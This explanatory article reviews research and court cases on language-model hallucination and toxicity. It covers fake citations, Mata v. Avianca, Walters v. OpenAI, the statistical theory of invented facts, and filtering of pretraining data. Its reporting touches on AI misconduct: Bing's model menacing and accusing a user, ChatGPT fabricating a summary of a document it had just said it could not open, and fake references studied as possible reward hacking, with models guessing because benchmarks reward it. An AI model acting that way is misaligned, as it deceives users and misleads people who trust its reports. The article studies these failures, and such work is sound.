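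This behavior probably had several causes. The model's training text ended before 2023, which would explain the wrong year. It probably based the accusation on pages it fetched during the chat, since it could find von Hagen's posts about its instructions by searching the web. The menacing style may come partly from forum quarrels or stories about rogue computers, but nobody has shown this. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes answered in the tone users took with it. On 17 February the company limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day, and it later relaxed these limits. The limits did not change the training text, so they could only reduce problems that grew with the length of a chat, and von Hagen's first exchange was short.

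### Invented references

Galactica's non-existent papers were an early case of what became the best-documented invented falsehood. A reference suits this kind of research because anyone can look it up. In 2023 the librarian William Walters and the sociologist Esther Wilder had ChatGPT produce brief literature reviews and searched for each of the publications listed in them. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, were fake. For GPT-4 the figure was 18%, according to Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*

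References are hard for a language model to get right because every part has to belong to the same work. If a model generates the author, year, title, journal and page numbers separately, and each is right 90% of the time, the whole reference is right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The 90% figure is invented, and real models don't choose the parts independently, but the example shows how a reference can look plausible in every part and still match no real work. A wrong page number is a smaller problem than a paper that doesn't exist, because the reader can still find the work.

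In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely produced fake references. The 55% figure therefore no longer applies to leading assistants.

Some other models still readily invent references when the question is hard enough. Naboulsi tested open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation, and another third called for little-cited works. His measure of fabrication rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations in the prompt made post-trained models fabricate far more, and much of the increase remained when he compared this with asking for a longer answer. The request had no such effect on the base models he tested first, but it raised fabrication in one he added later.

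A possible reason is that graders had rewarded answers for having references without checking whether they existed. Naboulsi considers this unproven, because post-trained models may just be doing what the prompt asks. To settle this, a researcher would have to change the reward during training and measure the effect. His questions were also much harder than the average user's, so the 56.7% does not estimate how often people encounter fake references.

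*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found that references to works that don't exist rose sharply once researchers began to use language models widely. By a conservative estimate, there were 146,932 of these invented references in 2025 alone. They tended to credit scholars who were already prominent. This would be expected if models build references from names that occur often in their training text, but checking whether cited works exist can't show how a model produced the references.

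### Mata v. Avianca and the count of court cases

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with made-up quotations, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's online database of court decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

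On 22 June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and punished them for defending the fake cases as well as for citing them.

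ChatGPT probably invented these cases. *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* is a real case, but it is unrelated to the fake *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. ChatGPT may have recombined familiar names, but nobody has traced how it produced this one.

Castel attached a copy of the fake case to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first included the case's full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. Within days, they replaced the text with an image. If they had left the text up, later readers and models could have copied a claim that ChatGPT had invented.

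Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, began his database in April 2025. It contains decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually fake citations but sometimes false quotations or other arguments. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He leaves out allegations that no court took up and doesn't try to cover every fake citation in court filings. In some of the cases, the court only issued a warning.

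The figure of 1,598, which has circulated since June 2026 as the number of American cases, is the worldwide total for 9 June (American Legal Blogger, 2026). UNC Law Library put the American total at 1,058 at the start of that month. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a news report from the same month, gives 1,116 American cases out of 1,600 from 35 countries. The small difference between the American figures probably reflects new entries during the month.

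*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the latest worldwide count, 2,334, on 23 November. The most recent American count is from 10 October, when 1,492 of the database's 2,184 cases were from the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found that 885 of the American cases involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The cases involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

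The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which fits Queen and Zou's finding about references. Some of the fall may be temporary, because Charlotin finds some decisions only months after courts issue them. Courts have also become stricter. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

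Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. UNC Law Library's article expresses more concern, because the database includes only people who were caught and whose judge mentioned it. Neither can give an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI.

### Walters v. OpenAI

An invented claim about a living person raises the question of who is responsible for it. On 3 May 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he then gave it a link to the full document, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but when he tried again it produced a summary anyway.

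According to this summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters of embezzling money from the foundation. Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, had no part in the lawsuit, and the real complaint accused nobody of embezzlement. Since ChatGPT could not read the document, it almost certainly invented the accusation. It may have named Walters because of his prominence in writing about gun rights, but this is a guess. Riehl soon checked the real complaint and never published the claim.

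Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia in June 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first defamation case about a chatbot. Judge Tracie Cason denied OpenAI's request to dismiss the case in January 2024 without giving reasons. In *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, Brown and Hummel (2024) advised companies that hallucinations might make them liable. After both sides had gathered evidence, OpenAI asked for judgment without a trial. Cason ruled in its favour on 19 May 2025 on three grounds, each enough to decide the case.

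ChatGPT's warnings mattered most for the first ground. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have. As Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains, OpenAI's terms of use warned that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information, and the conversation itself contained further warnings and contradictions. For example, ChatGPT had just told Riehl that it couldn't open the link. Riehl also had the real complaint to compare with the summary. He admitted that he had not believed the accusation, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) stresses this admission alongside the warnings.

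The second ground was fault. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was even negligent, and Cason counted the company's warnings and its work to reduce errors as evidence of care. Walters was also a public figure, and American law requires public figures to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) notes that he could not meet this standard. The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that the summary had caused him no actual loss, and he could not recover punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires.

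The ruling doesn't establish that a warning always protects a developer. It comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it, and the facts strongly favoured OpenAI. If an employer believed a similar summary about a private person and dismissed her, she would have evidence that a reader took the claim as fact and that it harmed her.

Steven Schwartz, who did the research in *Mata v. Avianca*, told the court that he had not thought ChatGPT could make up cases. He and Riehl used the same product in the same spring, with similar general warnings. Riehl had the original document and knew from experience that ChatGPT produced fiction. Schwartz asked ChatGPT itself whether the cases were real.

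## The statistical explanation of invented facts, 2023–2025

Models could learn the misconceptions in TruthfulQA from text people had written, but ChatGPT invented the *Varghese* case cited in *Mata v. Avianca*. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well must produce some falsehoods, even if every sentence in its training text is true. In September 2025, Kalai, by then at OpenAI, and Vempala extended the proof with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, and explained why later training had not stopped models from guessing.

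Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open the extended version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with a small test. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Facts without a pattern

A model that has learned how numbers work can write that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read that sentence anywhere, because the fact follows from a rule. Kalai and Vempala studied arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule. Their example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Posts about other people's lunches don't help a model infer what she ate.

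Kalai and Vempala estimated how much of a model's subject matter consists of arbitrary facts that it never saw in training, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 12 species appear in her notes exactly once. The estimated chance that her next sighting will be a new species is 12 in 100, because if we remove each sighting in turn and look for its species among the other 99, it is missing in exactly 12 cases.

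The same count works for facts in a training collection. If 12% of the statements occur only once, then roughly 12% of the statements in fresh text of the same kind will be new to the model. A calibrated model assigns a total probability of about 12% to statements it has never read. Among those, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the training text gives the model no way to distinguish them, so nearly all of the 12% goes to falsehoods.

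For a collection of n documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Each real lunch has so many possible false alternatives that the third deduction is close to zero. If half of all posts about lunches occurred only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. Each true birthday, however, has only 364 false alternatives, so the deduction is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which usually cancels the whole bound. The 2023 proof also covered only models that write without a prompt, and it did not account for answers such as "I don't know".

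### The "Is it valid?" problem

The 2025 paper avoids these limits by comparing writing with the apparently easier task of deciding whether a finished statement is valid. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones is unlikely to write only true ones.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a quiz. Half of its statements come from error-free text of the kind the model was trained on, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as accepted if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as rejected otherwise. The share of the quiz that the model gets wrong is err_iiv (for "is it valid"), and the share of errors in the text it writes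 is err. The theorem connects the two:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and the share of real text they make up.

Suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people come up equally often, and each person has one true date and 364 false ones. A model has learned 800 of the dates and has no information about the other 200. It gives each of the 800 true statements a probability of 1/1,000, which matches how often each one occurs. It spreads the remaining 20% of the probability evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people, so each gets 1/365,000.

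There are 364,000 possible errors, so the quiz threshold is 1/364,000. The model accepts the 800 statements it has learned and rejects everything else, including 200 true statements. It misclassifies a fifth of the true statements, which make up half the quiz, so err_iiv is 0.10. The ratio |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003. The accepted statements account for 80% of both the model's probability and real text, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.003, or 19.7%. The actual rate is slightly higher, at 19.9%, because the model produces the right date for an unknown person only once in 365 attempts.

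The general proof covers the two possible mistakes in the quiz separately. When a model accepts a false statement, that statement has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's writing but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. When a model rejects true statements, it rarely writes them, but if it is calibrated, it gives all the rejected statements together the same probability they have in real text. The true ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each is below the threshold of 1/|E|, and the rest must go to errors.

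### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound allows a model to make no errors if δ is large. The model in the birthday example could avoid errors by writing only about the 800 people whose dates it had learned. The accepted statements would then have 100% of its probability but make up only 80% of real text. That difference makes δ 0.20, which puts the bound just below zero. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes a more extreme case, in which a model always writes "I don't know". It never errs, and its δ is close to 1.

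Pretraining discourages both solutions. Because the training penalty is a negative logarithm, a model that gave no probability to the other 200 people would face an unlimited penalty when one of their birthdays appeared. Even giving the 800 learned statements 90% of the model's probability instead of 80% would raise the average penalty by about 0.04.

Kalai and colleagues prove this with calculus. They multiply the probabilities of all the accepted statements by a common factor, rescale so that all probabilities again sum to one, and calculate how the average penalty changes as the factor moves away from 1. The size of the slope is exactly δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in one direction lowers the penalty, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end pretraining with a small δ. The argument applies to the penalty on fresh text.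 A model can also lower its penalty on the training text by memorising it, so the training text has to be large and varied enough to represent text the model has not seen.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match became worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that their proof concerns a different kind of calibration, since choosing between four options is not the same as composing a statement.

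### The singleton rate

For arbitrary facts, the extended theorem again leads to a count of facts that appear only once in the training text. A question is a singleton if exactly one of the N training examples answers it, not counting "I don't know" as an answer. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N. Suppose a collection has ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's, and one each about two people known only from their obituaries. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four birthday questions are singletons.

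The theorem's error rate weights each person by how often they appear in the training text, so it applies when users ask about Einstein as often as that text mentions him. Someone who asked only about people from obituaries should expect far more errors.

Kalai and colleagues' Theorem 2 holds, with a probability of at least 99%, for any training method:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

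|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. The second term is therefore 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points, far less than the 82 points in the earlier proof. The third term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative and depends heavily on N. With a singleton rate of 20%, the results are as follows.

| Birthday statements in training (N) | Deduction for sample size | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
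|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | None (below zero) |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

With 10,000 training statements, the proof sets no minimum error rate, although the model could still make many errors. With 100 million, the minimum is almost 20%. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, at no more than about 20.1% with 100 million statements, so no general proof could raise the minimum by much.

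The singleton rate does not explain the invented references found in literature reviews and court filings. Publications are rarely singletons, because authors, journals and universities all list them, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suspect that the cause is limited capacity, since a model has to store the titles of millions of works.

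The 2025 paper attributes such cases to a poor model, one that cannot represent the facts well however often they appear in its training data. Older programs that predicted each word from the previous two are a simple example. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a program uses only "out of", so it has to complete both sentences in the same way. If the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time. Counting letters is a more recent example. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

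### Testing the link between singletons and errors

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data they made themselves so they could set the singleton rate. They first tested very simple models that predicted each item from the one before. Each model was trained on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 statements of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the theory, because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

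They then fine-tuned four language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies that gave a name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job and employer. Again, models trained on data with fewer singletons made up less. These models are tiny by current standards and learned the facts in fine-tuning, not pretraining, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the relationship than for its exact size.

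Miao and Kearns also found a way to reduce errors by making calibration worse. In the smaller T5 model, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last third of training. The share of false biographies fell by about 40%, and the model's accuracy at completing known facts stayed about the same. They suggest that the repetition moves probability towards statements the model has learned well and away from uncertain ones, where true and false look alike. But in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's assistants, late repetition increased errors, while repetition at the start reduced them by only 8–10%.

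This result is a problem for developers who remove every duplicate they can find, as the makers of Olmo 3 largely did, because a fact left in only one copy becomes a singleton. But Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up repeated facts too often. They also leave open whether repetition would harm skills such as arithmetic, which depend on learning a rule.

### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

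Post-training can still teach a model to say "I don't know". Developers have reduced errors this way, including many copied misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors remain because the most prominent tests reward guessing.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule a guess never scores less than an abstention, and it scores more on average if it has any chance of being right. Even a birthday picked at random has an expected score of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. An unhelpful answer gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some errors, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer could still score higher than "I don't know". Developers choose training methods and models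 partly by such scores.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem using results from two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks first on accuracy by two percentage points, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. When the newer model did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

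### Scoring by a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose taking off marks when models answer wrongly, as some schools do to discourage guessing. They add that the question should state the penalty. The person setting the test chooses a threshold t, and the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points.

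This formula makes the threshold the break-even point. An answer with probability c of being right has an expected score of c − (1−c) × t/(1−t), which is positive only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and a revised version in *Nature* corrects it.) Different thresholds affect a model that is 60% confident in its best answer as follows.

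| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

Stating the penalty would work better than hiding it, because a model could then use it to decide when to answer, guessing in a quiz but holding back on a medical question. Kalai and colleagues want the existing popular tests to adopt this scoring, because they think another specialised hallucination test would have little influence compared with all the tests that reward guessing.

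Kalai, Nachum and colleagues add an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). In February 2026, they gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The first two columns below are from the paper, and the last two are calculated from its scores by subtraction.

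| | Right, ordinary | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they tried. At a penalty of zero, this was partly because they changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

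The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### How a model recognises a familiar name

The proofs treat a model as a set of probabilities and do not explain what determines whether a trained assistant answers a question. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published a partial explanation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, by tracing its features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas.

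This model declined to answer by default, because a question to the assistant activated features that lead to an answer such as "I can't say". If the question contained a name familiar from training, other features became active and suppressed the first group. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

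The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model had not learned enough about his papers to answer correctly. A familiar name is an imperfect sign that the model has learned the requested fact, since the training text may mention a person thousands of times but his birthday only once.

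Anthropic's method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and other models may work differently. Still, the finding does not fit well with the idea that post-training always encourages guessing. In this model, post-training had produced a tendency to decline to answer, and the errors came from a crude test for when to answer anyway.

### How far the argument reaches

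Few real facts are as arbitrary as the theory requires. It assumes that every wrong answer looks as likely as the right one and that one answer gives no clue to another. Birthdays nearly fit these assumptions, but a model that has never read where an Italian poet was born can rule out most of the world's cities and will sometimes guess the birthplace correctly. Kalai and Vempala accept that models should invent less when facts follow patterns, as when people eat the same lunch every day.

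Other simplifications probably make the theory too optimistic. Real training text contains errors, and users ask questions that differ from anything in it, which should both increase falsehoods. But Kalai and Vempala allow that some real-world complications could reduce them, for example if models make fewer mistakes when a document contains several related facts. The singleton rate is therefore better for explaining which facts are at risk than for predicting how often a model will hallucinate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple counts can be used to estimate a model's hallucination rate, provided the model is well calibrated. Assistants often lose some calibration in post-training.

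The papers' authors deny that hallucination is inevitable, though people often cite the papers as proof that it is. The bound applies to calibrated models, and a developer can give up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only calculations and a fixed list of questions, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

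Ziwei Xu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, which proved that no computable model can give the correct output for every possible question. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as a hallucination, which usually includes "I don't know". The difference matters to users because an assistant that invents answers may do harm, while one that cannot answer everything is a nuisance.

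Theoretical work by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues and by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, which Kalai and colleagues cite, raises a more troublesome objection. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The program with the fixed list avoids errors, but it is nearly useless. A model that never hallucinates is therefore possible, but it may not be an assistant that people would want to use for open-ended work.

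The claim about tests has weaker support than the theorems. Right-or-wrong scoring certainly rewards guessing, but neither version of the paper shows that changing the scores would lead developers to train more careful models. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though, by its own figures, the model was slightly less accurate than o4-mini, which shows that a developer can resist the incentive. Better scoring would not remove the need for knowledge either. Search can supply many missing facts, but the old scoring still rewards guessing when search fails.

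### The price of abstaining

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, objected on commercial grounds. In a September 2025 article for *The Conversation*, he argued that users would soon abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions, and that measuring uncertainty properly takes much more computing because the system has to consider several possible answers. Both points have some force, since the safeguard in the *Nature* experiment needs two answers and a comparison for each question, and it withheld some of every model's correct answers.

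When a model abstains instead of guessing, users avoid wrong answers but also lose some right ones. Kalai and colleagues measured both effects by rerunning GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. Without an instruction to guess, the model abstained on 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When instructed to give its best guess every time, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Abstaining therefore lost about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. That is worthwhile for most purposes, but SimpleQA consists of hard questions. On everyday questions, where most guesses would be right, the same amount of abstention would lose far more right answers.

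Xing's 30% is also a guess about users. Many would probably accept an abstention about an obscure person's birthday more readily than one about a recipe. Instead of answering confidently or refusing, an assistant can also give a less precise answer, such as "some time in autumn", or say which part is uncertain, but the proposed scoring has only three categories: right, wrong and abstained.

Stated confidence thresholds are meant to let each user choose between getting more answers and getting fewer wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely include a threshold in their questions, so the assistant or the company that runs it has to choose for them. The wording of a question may not show how much a mistake would matter. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a birthday, where a mistake is usually harmless but could be serious in a hospital that uses the date to check that a patient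 is getting the right treatment.

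## Offensive output after filtering and safety training, 2023–2026

Developers use post-training to teach a model when to say "I don't know" and not to insult people. They can also act against insults earlier, by removing offensive pages before pretraining. DeepMind's 2021 experiments showed that removing such pages lowers toxicity scores but makes a model worse at predicting text by and about minorities. Later experiments examined another possible drawback, whether a model that has rarely seen abuse might be bad at recognising it and so harder to steer away from it in post-training.

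### Filters tested on 28 models

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion weights, changing one property of the training text at a time. They used C4 and the Pile, which mixes web pages with books, code and academic papers. For most of the toxicity filters, they scored every document with Perspective API and dropped those above a threshold. One filter instead dropped the least toxic documents.

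The table shows the results for C4. The columns for harmless and toxic prompts give the toxicity probability over 25 continuations. The last column gives the average change in question-answering scores compared with the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed | Share kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 42% | 85% | – |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | 40% | 81% | −0.7% |
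| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | 35% | 71% | −1.3% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | 30% | 65% | −2.1% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | 20% | 55% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (reverse filter) | 92% | 50% | 88% | +1.6% |

The strictest filter halved the chance of toxic output after a harmless prompt, but it removed 39% of the documents, and the chance after a toxic prompt was still 55%. The old list of "bad" words removed 21% of the documents and did nearly as well as the classifier on harmless prompts, lowering the chance of toxic output to 32%.

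Filtering also made the models worse at recognising abuse. The researchers trained each model further on labelled examples, then tested how well it separated offensive from harmless text. On the hardest of four tests, the unfiltered model had an 84% chance of ranking a hateful example above a harmless one, compared with 76% for the model with the strictest filter. The reverse filter gave better results than any ordinary toxicity filter on all four tests.

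Longpre and colleagues note that question answering may have suffered because the models trained on filtered text had less to learn from, but the kind of text removed must matter as well as the amount. When they used a quality filter, which favours pages resembling Wikipedia and books, question answering improved by 0.9% even though the filter had removed more than half of C4.

The quality filter did not reduce toxic output. With the filter at each of four strengths, the toxicity figure for harmless prompts was between 44% and 46%, compared with 42% without filtering. This is weak evidence that quality filters cause toxicity, because the researchers trained each model only once, and removing the best pages instead of the worst also gave 44%. But the increase fits Luccioni and Viviano's finding that well-written hate speech passes this kind of filter.

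No single source accounted for most of the toxic output either. When Longpre and colleagues left Common Crawl out of the Pile, removing 27% of the text, their combined measure of toxic output fell by only 2.1%, while question-answering performance fell by 4.9%. Leaving out books, a much smaller part, reduced toxic output by 6.2%. The books were well written but contained a lot of swearing and sex.

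Longpre and colleagues conclude from these results that developers should use pretraining to produce a model that recognises abuse, and curb offensive output by other means. Their measurements have the same weakness as DeepMind's in that Perspective API both filtered the training text and graded the output.

### Pages that promote harm and pages that discuss it

Mendu and colleagues want filters to keep pages that only discuss a harm, so they sorted pages into "safe", "topical" (reporting or discussing a harm) and "toxic" (promoting it). They did this for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, sexual content, illegal activity, self-harm, and "ideological harm", which includes misinformation.

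The team wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and used it to label a million pages from each of three collections. One of them, FineWeb, is a filtered version of Common Crawl.

| | All toxic pages | Toxic: hate and violence | Toxic: sexual | All topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

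The C4 and FineWeb filters seem to have removed much of the pornography but little of the hateful content. FineWeb's total is almost as high as Common Crawl's, partly because a larger share of its pages promote self-harm, a category that includes extreme dieting. Most pages in the "toxic" column are not abusive in the ordinary sense, because the column also includes pages such as smuggling guides and false health claims.

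The 0.2% figure for hate and violence in Common Crawl is far below the 4.0% to 6.4% that Luccioni and Viviano's detectors flagged in 2021. Those detectors also flagged debates about racism, which Mendu and colleagues would call topical. Estimates of hatred on the web depend heavily on whether they count such pages.

To check GPT-4o's labels, two experts classified 491 pages by hand. GPT-4o found 79% of the pages the experts considered toxic, and they agreed with 87% of its toxic labels. Perspective API found only 51%, and they agreed with 80% of its toxic labels. Perspective API was at a disadvantage because its makers designed it to detect a narrower range of harms in short comments.

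Running GPT-4o on billions of pages would be expensive, so the team used its labels to train a much smaller filter called HarmFormer. HarmFormer's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic pages found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.85. This score measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels, not with human judgement. For hate and violence the F1 score was only 0.51, because HarmFormer found 44% of the pages and 59% of its flags were correct.

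About 2,000 of every million Common Crawl pages promote hate or violence, by GPT-4o's count. At the same 44% detection rate, HarmFormer would miss about 1,120 of them. It would probably also raise more false alarms than the 59% suggests, because the team had reduced the number of safe pages in its data, and an ordinary crawl contains many more harmless pages that could be wrongly flagged. Many of HarmFormer's mistakes involved news reports that quoted hateful statements without endorsing them.

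Mendu and colleagues tested six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families on 10,376 openings taken from web pages. GPT-4o judged 26.7% of the continuations toxic. The rate was just under 10% after safe openings and 76% after toxic ones, but GPT-4o read each opening and continuation together, so the opening may often have caused the toxic rating. The team had also cut the passages off where a toxic continuation was most likely, so ordinary text would produce fewer toxic continuations. They have not trained a model on text cleaned by HarmFormer, so its effect on a model's output is unknown.

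### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the opposite of filtering. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3 with about a billion weights. They used the same amount of text from C4 for every version and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice.

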